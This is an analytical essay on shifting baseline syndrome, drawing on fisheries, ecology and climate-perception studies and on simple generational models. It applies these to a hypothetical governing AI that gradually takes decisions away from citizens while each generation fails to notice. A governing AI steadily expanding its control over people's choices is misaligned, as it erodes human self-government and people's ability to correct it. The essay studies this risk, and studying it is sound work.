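# Shifting baseline syndrome under a governing AI: how generations could forget what was lost

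## What is shifting baseline syndrome, and how could it apply to a society governed by AI?

Shifting baseline syndrome is the gradual change, from one generation to the next, in what people accept as normal. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named it in a one-page essay in 1995. He observed that fisheries scientists tend to treat the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers as the natural state, and judge every later change against that. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the newcomers take the smaller stocks as their baseline. Each generation may measure the decline during its own working years quite accurately, but nobody adds the declines together, and the profession slowly gets used to the loss of whole species.

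A baseline is the reference point a person uses to judge whether things have got better or worse. Any comparison over time needs one, but according to Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, a problem arises when people base it on their own experience, or that of their immediate predecessors, and discount everything earlier. The ecologists Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, apply the idea to everyone, not just scientists. They say that without information about the past or experience of it, members of each new generation accept the situation in which they grew up as normal.

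Lawmakers can make the same mistake. An article in The Solutions Journal describes laws that order a fish population to be rebuilt to its level of, say, 20 years ago, when it was already depleted. Soga and Gaston give the example of the Dogger Bank, a part of the North Sea that people have exploited since before the 16th century. Historical records show a long decline in its fish, yet planners based its conservation targets on present-day data alone. A regulator could meet such a target and still leave the area with far fewer fish than it once had.

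Others had noticed the pattern before Pauly named it. In 1903 H. C. Dannevig, who ran fisheries investigations in Australia, compared fishers' answers when asked whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. Alleway and colleagues recount that the answers changed steadily with the fishers' age, which Dannevig took as a sign of how the stock was changing. The landscape architect Ian McHarg's *Design with Nature* (1969) compares the modern American landscape with the continent before European settlement, giving readers who have known only highways and suburbs a reference point older than living memory.

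It may not be the right reference point, however. In *Landscape architecture, Ian McHarg and green environmental ethics*, Turner finds McHarg's discussion short and unsatisfactory, and warns that "nature" has dozens of senses. Alleway and colleagues raise a more serious objection to pristine baselines in general, which is that they can erase from history the Indigenous people who managed the land for thousands of years. Colonisers used such pictures to justify taking that land. Soga and Gaston concede that there is no single correct baseline for a natural environment. Choosing a baseline will be even harder when the thing in decline is a freedom.

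The psychologist Peter Kahn reached a similar idea through a 1995 study with Batya Friedman, in which he interviewed 72 children from a poor Black neighbourhood of Houston, a city with oil refineries and badly polluted waterways. About two-thirds of the children said they knew about air and water pollution, and many could explain it well, but only a third thought that Houston had any. In *Environmental Amnesia*, Kahn attributes this gap to the children having seen little of cleaner places that they could compare with Houston. The study looked at one generation at one time, so it cannot show that a baseline shifted. There is also a simpler possible explanation, which is that a seven-year-old may know the word "pollution" from school and never connect it with the smell of a refinery.

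Kahn went on to call the wider problem environmental generational amnesia, which *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (Kahn, 2026) defines as each generation constructing its idea of a normal natural world from the environment of its childhood. This differs from Pauly's syndrome, although many writers treat the two as one. Pauly's scientists acquired their baseline as adults at work, and could in principle look up older catch figures. Kahn's children build their whole understanding of the world from what surrounds them, as the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget held that children do. Kahn argues that the result makes sense from the inside but doesn't match the facts. People born under a new form of government would be in the same position as these children.

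### Four kinds of misperception

Writers often use "shifting baselines" for any failure to notice slow change, so the term covers several failures with different causes. Suppose a lake was clear in 1950 and is murky in 2020.

A woman born beside the lake in 2000 thinks lakes are normally murky. This is generational amnesia, which occurs when younger people never experienced the earlier state and nobody told them about it. "Amnesia" is a slightly odd word for it, since the woman's memory works fine. She never had the missing knowledge, so it must come from an outside source.

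Her grandfather swam in the lake as a boy, when it was clear, but now he says it always looked more or less like this. This is personal amnesia, in which people who experienced an earlier state come to believe it was like the present. An old photograph might correct his memory.

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change, even one that happens in front of the observer. In a film, for example, an actor's jacket might hang over his shoulder in one shot and on the back of the chair in the next. People are surprisingly bad at spotting such changes. A ferryman who crossed the lake every day for forty years while thinking about the timetable may never have formed an impression of the water that he could later forget.

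In memory illusion, by contrast, a person remembers a change that did not happen. For instance, an angler might swear that trout used to be twice as big, even though catch records show no difference.

The woman, the grandfather and the ferryman would all tell a pollster that the lake has not got worse. To tell their cases apart, a researcher needs to know how old they are, what each of them once saw and, from an independent source, what happened to the water. Reports of decline, like the angler's, need the same check. Shifting baseline syndrome across generations comes mainly from the woman's kind of forgetting, but the grandfather's kind makes it worse, because he might otherwise have told her what the lake used to be like.

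### A governing AI with a small value error

No AI governs any society today, and few authors have applied Pauly's concept directly to one that might. In this thought experiment, a society entrusts an AI (the "governing AI") with running its main institutions over many generations. The AI has a "value error", meaning that what it pursues differs from what people had good reason to want.

Suppose a capable, honest AI, built by people who meant well, runs the hospitals, schools and planning offices. Its one flaw is that it gives slightly too little weight to people deciding things for themselves, compared with how well things turn out. Towns used to hold a meeting to vote on the route of a new road. The AI's routes are cheaper and quieter, so the meeting becomes a consultation, and after thirty years in which hardly anyone attends, the consultation is replaced by a notice. Patients used to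 choose between treatments, but over time they only confirm a recommendation, and eventually they receive the treatment without being asked. School-leavers pick from a short list of occupations that the AI correctly predicts they will enjoy.

Every step saves somebody trouble. Some of those who remember the town meetings miss them, and others are relieved they are gone. Their great-grandchildren read about town meetings much as schoolchildren now read about guilds. If one of them is asked whether she runs her own life, she says yes, and by the standard of her own youth she is right. The AI has caused erosion, a slow decline in something valued, without lying or censoring anything. A decline too slight to trouble any one generation can still be large after ten.

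Kahn connects environmental forgetting with an early fictional example, E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground, depend on a global Machine for all their needs, and have learned to fear the natural world. Kahn worries that the characters have come to accept the Machine's video calls as good enough, even though the calls do not carry nuances of expression.

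The closest existing argument concerns privacy. In *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan (2024) apply Pauly's concept from fisheries to surveillance. They argue that each generation is used to the amount of privacy it had when young, and so judges new intrusions against a level that earlier intrusions had already lowered. Although the essay is short and not based on a survey, it shows that the concept makes sense for something people value but cannot measure as they measure fish stocks, and that the decline it describes can happen without anyone having a harmful long-term plan.

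Most related writing on AI deals with people who use AI tools now, and more with the loss of skills than the loss of a reference point. *The Generational Long View of AI*, which introduces a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, considers what could happen if AI systems are remarkably successful. It describes a "silent cognitive erosion" in which, over generations of reliance on AI, citizens and institutions may lose the independent judgement needed to oversee it, while efficiency and convenience keep improving. The framework is explicitly heuristic and makes no predictions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives a reason why ordinary measurement would miss this process. What people learn and practise depends partly on the AI systems around them, so each new system is used by a population that earlier systems helped to form. A metric that scores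 the combined output of human and machine does not capture this change, and could keep rising while the human contributes less and less. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that a system optimised for immediate convenience or productivity can hide how its widespread use gradually reshapes human agency.

People can lose a baseline without losing the skill that went with it. The great-grandchildren in the example might be shrewd, argumentative people who could run an excellent town meeting but never think to want one. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) addresses the baseline more directly. It suggests that older adults may come to AI with a more settled distinction between persons and machines, while younger people grew up with software that talks. If so, younger people would revise their views of AI more easily because those views would have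 to change less. This is still a hypothesis, and it concerns whether machines have minds, not who should govern.

### The argument in four premises

Stated step by step, the worry about a governing AI is this:

1. The AI's rule erodes something of value.
2. Each generation takes the world of its youth as normal.
3. Correcting the AI depends on people noticing the erosion and objecting to it.
4. Nothing else restores the earlier reference point.

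So the value error persists.

The first premise is a supposition, and shifting baseline syndrome doesn't show that it is true. The same psychology would operate if the AI's rule made life better. Soga and Gaston mention "lifting baselines", where an environment improves and people's idea of normal rises with it. Children raised under an excellent governing AI would take for granted things their ancestors longed for, and might still complain. People's contentment or discontent under such a government is therefore only weak evidence about whether anything has been lost. The premise also assumes that making fewer decisions would be a loss and not just a change in what people care about. People who hated town meetings would dispute that.

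*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) provides evidence for the second premise. It reviewed 73 case studies and found that younger people tend to hold lower baselines. Those studies are about the natural environment, so extending them to freedoms and civic practices is an inference. The argument also depends on a strong form of the premise, that people judge change mainly against the world of their youth. People can take that world as normal and still know other standards from their parents, from books, or from a neighboring country. If those standards carry much weight, people can see the erosion again.

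The third premise, about institutions, holds if the AI's designers left correction to elections, complaints or approval ratings, because in all of these people compare the present with what they consider normal. High approval would then seem to show that nothing was wrong. Even if people noticed a loss, someone would still have to object and get the objection acted on. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) warns of a double drift, in which people who rely on AI become less able to articulate and defend their values while AI systems built without robust human input move further from human-compatible goals. The philosopher Charles Ess says that citizens need patience, courage and ethical judgement, among other capacities, to take part in a democracy, and he is pessimistic about how these will fare by 2035 as AI develops.

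But a society can correct for shifting baselines without relying on anyone's memory or sense of what is normal. Schneier and Raghavan note that fisheries scientists now work out what a healthy marine ecosystem as a whole would look like, derive a sustainable catch from that, and give the figure to regulators, who make it a legal limit. Their essay recommends the same approach for privacy. For a governing AI, the equivalent would be a fixed list of decisions that must stay with citizens, and a body with the power to enforce it. It is much less clear that anyone could derive such a list the way biologists derive a catch limit, and the list would reflect the baseline of the generation that wrote it.

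A sufficiently durable bureaucracy could also satisfy all four premises. But human leaders lose elections, fall out with each other and die, and their successors sometimes want something different. A governing AI could stay in office for ten generations with the same error in its values. The conclusion is only that the error would persist. For the damage to speed up, there would have to be something like the feedback loops that Soga and Gaston describe for the environment, where people who tolerate a degraded state lose the motive to prevent further degradation. An AI would create such a loop if it took over more decisions whenever resistance fell, but not if it made a single fixed mistake.

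The fourth premise concerns records. A society with a governing AI would presumably have archives, and the AI could keep a fuller account of the world before its rule than any human official has. If people can read that account and adopt its standard, the premise is false and the argument fails. Kahn (2026), in *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*, doubts that it is so easy. On Kahn's reading, Pauly's concept assumes that the historical record and current knowledge can reasonably correct people's course, whereas a baseline formed in early childhood lies deeper and is harder to shift. Soga and Gaston take the more hopeful view that a lack of historical data is the fundamental driver of the syndrome, though they too admit that very good data has not always convinced people.

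In north-central Arizona, a century without fire made ponderosa pine forests much denser than they had been. When researchers asked residents about thinning the trees to restore the earlier state, those who lived nearest the forests were less likely to agree. The researchers inferred that these residents were used to dense stands and had trouble seeing a thinned forest as healthy. They may be wrong, since people who live beside a forest may have other reasons to dislike felling and smoke. If they are right, people governed by an AI could read in an accurate history that towns once voted on their roads, and feel only relief that they no longer have to.

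## How strong is the evidence that people forget a decline across generations?

An old fisher and a young one can disagree about the state of the sea even if neither has forgotten anything. The old one may be romanticising his youth, or the young one may have started in a good year. Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, therefore set conditions for diagnosing the syndrome. The environment must really have changed, and researchers must compare people's accounts of the change with independent data. If both conditions are met, differences by age or experience point to generational amnesia, and mistakes by people who lived through the change point to personal amnesia.

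Papworth and colleagues applied these conditions to cases that included hunters in Gabon and villagers in Yorkshire. They found generational amnesia in what the hunters said about their prey, and both kinds of amnesia in what the villagers said about local birds. The researchers were cautious about trusting such interviews, warning in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* that time can warp individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

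Most later studies lack that kind of monitoring data and compare age groups instead. Soga and Gaston's 2024 review covered 73 of these studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of perception because four studies reported two each. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 measures and younger people in 9, while 13 were unclear or conflicting. Older people therefore held the higher baseline in 71% of all measures, or in 85.9% (95% confidence interval 75.0% to 93.4%) when the 13 are excluded.

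| Context | Measures | Older people higher | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people higher | Older higher, as share of clear results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 | 77.4% |
| Natural resource depletion | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 95.7% |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 85.7% |
| Biodiversity loss | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | too few to test |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 | 85.9% |

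These figures come from a method called vote counting. Soga and Gaston lacked the comparable statistics from each study that they needed to pool effect sizes, so they gave each measure one vote according to its direction. A measure that combined several results, such as trends for several species in one habitat, got a vote only if more than 70% of them pointed the same way. They then ran a sign test, which works like checking whether a coin is fair. If age made no difference, about 32 of the 64 votes should go each way, and a split as lopsided as 55 to 9 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

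But each study's vote counts the same whether the gap between old and young was large or small, whether or not it was statistically significant, and whether the study questioned a dozen people or a thousand. The sign test also only rules out chance. If most of the studies share a bias, most of the votes will favor one side, just as they would if the effect were real.

The gap between generations seems to vary a great deal. Soga and Gaston cite a study in Alaska where the share of people who thought water had become dirtier or scarcer was over 70% lower among younger generations than among older ones. In Italy, the youngest fishers listed over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did. Other studies found almost no difference, and Soga and Gaston could not calculate an average.

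The studies scored an average of 2.0 out of 5 for quality, which Soga and Gaston class as moderate. Only about one in six justified its sample size, none compared the people who answered with those who didn't, and only half considered any other factor, such as gender, that might explain the result. In 60 of the 77 measures, the people questioned were fishers, farmers or others who make their living directly from natural resources. They have a financial reason to notice change that the average citizen lacks, so it's unclear whether the result would be stronger or weaker for everyone else.

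The near-unanimous result for resource depletion, which mostly means fisheries, deserves some suspicion. Soga and Gaston point out that fisheries researchers often set out to find an effect of age or experience, and may not have published when they found none. The high figure could also be real, since fish stocks have fallen steeply and there may be more for young fishers to be unaware of. The climate studies are presumably less exposed to publication bias, because age was more often one variable among many. If so, their figure of 77% is a better guide than the 96% for resource depletion.

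### Older people have had longer to see change

Suppose rainfall in a valley has declined steadily for fifty years. A researcher asks two farmers, aged 65 and 25, how much it has changed since they started farming. The older farmer reports a large change and the younger one a small change, and both are right. A vote count would still record this as a case of older people holding a higher baseline.

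Soga and Gaston included studies that asked this kind of question as well as studies that asked what people consider normal or healthy, and they acknowledge that asking about change is less direct. The objection would have much less force if the young farmer said that a dry valley was normal. But none of the 73 studies followed the same population over time, so nobody can tell from them whether a community's baseline is falling or whether its young people will know as much as its old people once they have lived as long.

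The same problem affects research on plants. Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, reviewed 84 studies that compared what people of different ages knew about useful plants, and found some evidence of the syndrome in 54% of them. Their test was lenient. They counted a study if younger people knew less and either the locals or the researchers mentioned, usually anecdotally, that some plant or other resource was getting scarcer. They also warn that learning takes time, so older people would know more plants even in an unchanging forest.

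In 7% of the studies, young and old people knew about the same amount. Most of these studies covered only one or a few species, which the researchers had tended to choose because they mattered to the local culture. If this pattern holds for things other than plants, a society would forget its minor customs long before its central ones. Whether it does is very uncertain, because a tree that people use every week is easier to remember than a right they seldom exercise.

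Fishers with long experience can report far more decline than newer ones. For *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, Bender, Machado and colleagues (2014) interviewed 214 fishers at Arraial do Cabo, in Rio de Janeiro state, Brazil. Line fishers with more than 30 years of experience named an average of 10.5 overexploited species and 11.3 depleted fishing sites, while those with less than 16 years named an average of 2.0 of each. Other data confirm the decline. Bluefish landings fell between 1992 and 2008, and divers who counted fish along fixed strips of seabed had not recorded the large parrotfish *Scarus trispinosus* since 1995.

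This comes closer to meeting the conditions that Papworth and colleagues set, but someone who has fished for 35 years can list more names whatever he considers normal, because he has visited more sites and landed more species. Many beginners also recognised that stocks had fallen. In the whole sample, 177 fishers did, and even if the other 37 were all beginners, nearly half of the 70 beginners must have done so. They seem to have known that there was a decline but not how large it was. Perhaps more tellingly, only beginner spearfishers named surgeonfishes as fish they hunt, apparently because the others did not think them worth spearing.

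The gap can also appear quickly. Spearfishing at Arraial do Cabo is only about fifty years old, so Bender and colleagues classed spearfishers with more than 15 years of practice as experienced and those with less than 8 as beginners. The experienced group named an average of 8.9 overexploited species and the beginners 1.4, although some members of the two groups had started less than ten years apart. In this setting, a "generation" may be much shorter than the time between parents and children.

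By contrast, a recent study in north-eastern Brazil found no age difference, in either community it surveyed, in how people thought the availability of medicinal trees had changed. *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) compared a community beside a degraded forest with one beside a forest that a sugar company guards against fire and logging. The researchers expected a wider gap between young and old beside the degraded forest. Residents listed the medicinal trees they knew, then said whether each of ten common ones had become more or less available since their childhood or first contact with it. Some of the older age groups did know more species than some of the younger ones.

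The researchers suggest that elders had kept passing on what they knew, and that people still came across the trees in small orchards even where the forest was in poor shape. But the team had satellite data on forest loss since 2000 and no count of those ten trees from earlier decades. Equal answers from young and old could mean that the young had learned from the old, that the trees had never become scarce, or that the old had forgotten too.

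da Silva and colleagues also mapped which age groups had taught others about the trees. Beside the degraded forest, teaching depended more heavily on a few well-connected age groups, so their loss would do more damage. With only seven age groups in each community, this is closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

### Marking the answers against measurements

Harbin, in north-eastern China, allows a better test because there are official records of the state of nature there, which got worse and then improved. In the 2000s the city began to build Qunli New Town over farmland, fishponds and marsh beside the Songhua River. The river had 79 species of fish in the 1970s and 34 in 2000, but 64 by 2020, after restoration and restocking. Water quality and green space have also improved since 2009.

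Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, used these records to check people's beliefs. Gao lived in the new town for several months and interviewed 42 people. The team then collected 1,018 usable responses to an online survey and scored each person on 14 questions about the environment before and after the building work.

The year in which a person first got to know the place predicted their score, but their age did not. In the model, each year's delay lowered the expected number of correct answers by about 1.7%, so somebody who came ten years after a neighbour would get about 16% fewer right, other things being equal. For questions about the earlier environment alone, the ten-year difference was about 21%. Among fishers who spend their lives in one port, older people have also known the place longer, so it is easy to mistake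 the effect of exposure for an effect of age. Age is a poorer guide to exposure in a city full of newcomers, and a community could lose its baseline through migration even if nobody died.

People who were interested in visiting nature, spent longer on each visit or had more education also scored higher. Direct contact, meaning being able to touch and smell the place, made only a borderline difference. People who got their information from state-run television gave about 8% fewer correct answers about the earlier environment. One 28-year-old bank clerk had wrongly gathered from television that the river had not been seriously polluted this century. But the survey can't show that television caused the errors, since people who rely on it may differ in other ways. Answers counted as correct if they matched official documents, which were the best data the team could get.

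People who had lived in or often visited the old town knew less about the new one. An 88-year-old retired engineer who had worked at the town's pumping plant told Gao, "I don't go there now. Why would I". Witnesses like him can describe the past but may not be able to say how the present differs from it.

Most respondents judged the direction of change correctly for green space, water quality and fish. This is evidence against the claim that people generally fail to notice slow change, although the changes in Qunli were fairly abrupt and some were hard to miss. The most common error was to say that things had only improved. Gao and colleagues treat this error as personal amnesia when it came from people who had been there before the recovery began. Whether the number of fish species rose or fell depends on the starting point, since the river gained 30 species after 2000 but still had 15 fewer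 than in the 1970s.

When the team asked people why they were unsure of their answers, 34% said they were newcomers and 32% said they had paid little attention to nature on their visits. Only 16% said they had forgotten something they once knew. People can misjudge why they don't know something, but if these answers are roughly right, most of the missing knowledge was never learned.

### A baseline can move within a few years

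The best evidence on how fast a baseline can move within a person's lifetime comes from weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between 2014 and 2016 (*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, 2019). For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the average for the same county and week in 1981–1990. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, lasting differences between counties, and the number of Twitter users.

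People posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in a cold season or unusually hot in a hot and humid one. If the same unusual cold came back year after year, the extra posts had disappeared after about five years. For heat they faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. From the figures for cold weather, Moore and colleagues derived a formula for the temperature that people treat as normal:

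$$B_{y} = \sum_{k=2}^{8} a_k \, T_{y-k}$$

Here $B_y$ is the baseline for a given county and week in year $y$, $T_{y-k}$ is the temperature in the same county and week $k$ years earlier, and the weights $a_k$ add up to 1. Temperatures from two to four years earlier get the most weight, and those from more than eight years earlier are left out. The formula gives a 50-year-old and a 20-year-old the same baseline, so the shift it describes does not depend on one generation replacing another.

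The researchers then applied the formula to climate projections for a high-emissions scenario. The United States becomes far hotter over this century than it was in 1981–2010, but the average year is only slightly warmer than the moving baseline, and about a quarter of years are cooler.

People might have stopped remarking on the temperatures because they had adapted and no longer minded. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual heat and cold made these posts more negative, and the effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure. A government that judged the problem by counting complaints would have concluded that it was going away, even though people felt as bad as before.

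It is less clear that anyone had forgotten the cooler weather. The study measures surprise, which is related to memory but not the same. Someone may stop posting about hot Marches because they are no longer news, and still remember that March used to be cooler. Moore and colleagues also limit their result to average temperatures, and say that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

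### Do lower baselines reduce the demand for repair?

It is well established that older and younger people often give different accounts of the environment. The worry about a governing AI also assumes that people with a lower baseline will ask for less to be put right, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

Kahn's interviews with children in Houston show that people can hold an environmental value without seeing that it applies to the place where they live. Most of the children did not think their own city was polluted, but Kahn and Friedman reported in *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995) that most of them also believed that polluting a waterway violated a moral obligation. Kahn recalls one child who objected to air pollution because it could make somebody else ill. Someone who still held the value might ask for repair as soon as a visitor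 pointed out the problem, whereas someone who had lost it would not.

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) tested the link more directly in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*. They describe it as the first empirical study of how the syndrome affects the public's view of what needs conserving. Their online survey covered ten British bird species. According to Euronews (2020), respondents compared how common the birds were now with how common they had been when the respondents were 18, and older people judged the changes more accurately. Jones told Euronews that younger, less experienced people were also less likely to see a need to help species in national decline.

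Age was not the best predictor here either. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that understanding the trends was more closely associated with being able to recognise the species by sight, and that people got their information from books as well as experience. This is encouraging, since a person can learn to recognise a skylark at any age. But a survey of this kind doesn't show whether people who agree that a bird needs help would vote, pay or give up land for it.

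Soga and Gaston cite a few other studies in which shifted baselines are associated with weaker support for conservation, including one by McClenachan and colleagues (2018) on people's willingness to pay. Their count of 55 out of 64 is not evidence for this link, because they excluded studies that measured only support for action, to avoid confusing people's baselines with their attitudes. They say researchers should assess the effect on action next. In a simple first test, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change across US counties was related to how unusual temperatures were relative to the moving baseline. They too say that the link with support for climate policy needs more research.

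Professionals may behave differently from the public. Soga and Gaston argue that a shifted baseline can lead managers to set targets too low, but they cite Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers*, as contrary evidence. Even the low targets for the Dogger Bank may not be a case of forgetting. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* recounts that the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee set them in 2012 from the previous ten years of data. The planners may have known that the fish had once been more plentiful, and used recent data because it was the most reliable they had. If so, the targets were low because of the planners' choice of data, and a public with a longer memory would have had to challenge that choice to get higher ones.

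## How can a large loss build up while each generation sees little of it?

No study in Soga and Gaston's review followed one population over time, so this section uses a small model to illustrate how a large loss might build up from one generation to the next. The model's numbers are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

Suppose a governing AI takes over people's decisions very slowly. Each year people take 0.5% fewer decisions for themselves than the year before, so 1,000 decisions become 995, then about 990. After $t$ years the share that remains is

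$$S_t = 0.995^{\,t}$$

After a generation of 25 years, 88.2% remains and 11.8% has gone. After eight generations, or 200 years, only 36.7% remains, a loss of 63.3%. (Eight losses of 11.8% do not make 94%, because each one comes out of a smaller total.)

A woman who starts paying attention to public life at 20, accepts what she finds as normal, and dies at 80 would see 26% of people's decisions pass to the AI in those 60 years. Her great-granddaughter, born 75 years after her, would also see 26% pass to the AI, but from a total already 31% smaller than the one the older woman started with. The loss keeps growing for 200 years, yet nobody sees more than about a quarter of the decisions people made in her youth pass to the AI.

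### Who would notice?

People don't register every small change. If they notice only losses above 15%, the woman has to wait

$$\frac{\ln 0.85}{\ln 0.995} \approx 32 \text{ years}$$

and notices at about 52. Anyone younger thinks that things are much as they have always been.

Many people still notice. If adults were spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, about 46% of them would be past 52. This share never grows, because others turn 52 as the oldest die. The same proportion of adults therefore notices a loss in year 200 as in year 60, although the total loss has more than doubled in between, and the oldest still put the loss at 26%.

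Speed makes a large difference:

| Decisions lost each year | Lost between ages 20 and 80 | Age at which people notice | Lost after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | never | 18% |
| 0.25% | 14% | never | 39% |
| 0.5% | 26% | 52 | 63% |
| 1% | 45% | 36 | 87% |
| 2% | 70% | 28 | 98% |

If the loss is slower than about 0.27% a year, people die before they have seen enough of it to notice. At 2% a year, they notice at age 28 and have most of their lives left to object. So for a given total loss, slow erosion is harder to notice, though it also leaves more time for somebody to discover it by other means.

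The steady 46% depends on the decline being proportional. If the AI took over a fixed five decisions a year out of the original 1,000, the decline would become easier to see as the total shrank. The first generation would need 30 years to see a 15% loss, while people who came of age a century later, with 500 decisions left, would need only 15 years.

### Do people keep the baseline of their youth?

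The woman in the example compares everything with the world as she found it at 20. The economists Schumacher and Zou (2007), in *Pollution perception*, build a similar assumption into a model in which the pollution that a generation perceives is

$$H_t = P_t - hP_{t-1}$$

Here $P_t$ is the actual level of pollution, $P_{t-1}$ is the level one generation earlier, and $h$ is a number from 0 to 1. If $h$ is 0, people perceive all the pollution. If $h$ is 1, they treat the level they were born into as neutral and perceive only what has been added since. As partial support, Schumacher and Zou cite a study in which migrants from the countryside found a city noisier than migrants from other large cities did.

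Their formula subtracts one level from another, whereas the calculation above uses percentages. In the example, each generation loses the same percentage of what remains, but the number of decisions lost falls from 118 of the original 1,000 in the first generation to 49 in the eighth. People who count decisions might therefore conclude that the problem is going away by itself.

Schumacher and Zou also assume that people do not adapt to pollution within their own lifetimes. The Twitter evidence suggests that they do adapt, at least to weather. Suppose people judged their freedoms as Moore and colleagues found that they judge temperatures, against the last eight years at most. At a loss of 0.5% a year, nobody would ever see more than 4% disappear. The AI could take almost 2% of the remaining decisions every year without anyone seeing a 15% loss. It is unknown whether people forget a lost vote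 as quickly as a mild winter, but the model probably overestimates how much loss a 52-year-old would see, because it assumes that she compares the present with her youth.

Old Chinese chronicles suggest a baseline closer to a generation in length. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares written records of droughts and floods in the Yellow River basin between 1470 and 1900 with tree rings, which give a separate measure of how wet each year was. The written records matched the tree rings better when the researchers judged each year's tree-ring value against the preceding 20 to 40 years than against the whole period. Chroniclers who compared the weather with what they had seen in their own lifetimes would produce this pattern.

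The improvement is small, however. The correlation between the two series was initially only 0.19. Adjusting the baseline raised it by at most about 5% over the whole period, and by up to about 20% within two-century stretches.

Song and colleagues then built what seems to be the published model most similar to the one here. They simulated observers who are born, record unusual years and die. When these observers judged the weather against their own experience, the best-fitting window was again about a generation long and proportional to their lifespan, but no such window appeared when they used a shared archive instead. In the main version, the simulated climate varies around a constant average, so the simulation bears on where people get their baseline but not on how much loss they miss when conditions steadily worsen.

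### What elders pass on

So far the young have learned nothing from the old. To change that, let $w$ be the transmission weight, the share of a new generation's baseline that comes from its elders' baseline and not from its own experience. Then

$$B_n = wB_{n-1} + (1-w)S_n$$

where $B_n$ is the baseline of generation $n$ when it comes of age and $S_n$ is the state of things it finds. If a share $r$ of that state survives each generation, then $S_n = r^n$, and in the example $r$ is 0.882. The founding generation's baseline is correct, so $B_0 = S_0 = 1$. The loss that generation $n$ believes in is the gap between its baseline and what it finds, as a share of the baseline: $1 - S_n/B_n$.

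With $w = 0.5$, a young man in the first generation after the founders finds 882 decisions where there used to be 1,000. His parents tell him about the 1,000, and he settles on a baseline of 941, halfway between. He believes that about 6% has gone, when the true figure is 12%. His children find 778 decisions, and he tells them that 941 was normal. They believe that about 9% has gone, when the true figure is now 22%.

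Dividing the formula for $B_n$ by $S_n$ shows where this leads. If $b_n$ stands for $B_n/S_n$, then

$$b_n = \frac{w}{r}\,b_{n-1} + (1-w)$$

When $w$ is smaller than $r$, $b_n$ settles at $r(1-w)/(r-w)$, and the loss people believe in levels off at

$$\frac{w(1-r)}{r(1-w)}$$

For $w = 0.5$ this ceiling is 13%, and for $w = 0.8$ it is 53%.

| Years | True loss | Believed loss, $w = 0.5$ | Believed loss, $w = 0.8$ | Believed loss, $w = 0.9$ |
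|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 6% | 10% | 11% |
| 50 | 22% | 9% | 17% | 20% |
| 100 | 39% | 12% | 27% | 33% |
| 200 | 63% | 13% | 38% | 51% |
| 400 | 87% | 13% | 48% | 69% |
| Eventually | 100% | 13% | 53% | 100% |

Each generation hears about some earlier loss and sees some new loss. Less of an older loss is passed on, because every retelling mixes in a bit more of the present. If the memory fades faster than the thing itself, people eventually forget old losses as quickly as they learn of new ones, and their estimate of the total loss stops growing. The estimate keeps growing towards the full loss if the thing disappears at least as fast as the memory, which happens when $w \geq r$.

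Even then, people misjudge how much there was to begin with. With $w = 0.9$, the generation that comes of age after 400 years believes that 69% has gone, but its baseline is only 44% of the original.

Elders help people notice a loss much more than they help them know its size. At $w = 0.5$ the ceiling lies just below the 15% threshold. If people add what they have heard to what they have seen, a 20-year-old who already believes in a 13% loss needs less than four more years to pass 15%. She notices at 24 instead of at 52, when she would have noticed without her elders. With $w$ above about 0.53, later generations would already be past the threshold when they came of age.

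This makes $w$ the most important number in the model, and nobody knows its value. Soga and Gaston call the size and speed of real baseline shifts a crucial question for research, and the weight presumably varies with how much a family talks about politics. Slower erosion also reduces the largest loss people will come to believe in. At 0.1% a year, even with a transmission weight of 0.8, they never believe that more than 10% has been lost.

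### A sudden drop

Suppose the AI took the whole 63% in a single year and then stopped. Every adult would know how much had gone. Their descendants would know of the loss only from what they were told, because they would see no further loss themselves. With $w = 0.5$, the first generation to come of age afterwards would believe in a loss of 46%, the fourth in 10% and the eighth in less than 1%. If the same loss happened gradually, the eighth generation would believe in 13%. With $w = 0.8$, the eighth generation would also believe in a smaller loss after a sudden drop (22%) than after a gradual one (38%).

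After a sudden loss, everyone alive knows in full what was lost and has a chance to reverse it. If that generation fails, later ones forget more completely. This does not make gradual erosion safer, because no generation living through it ever knows the full loss.

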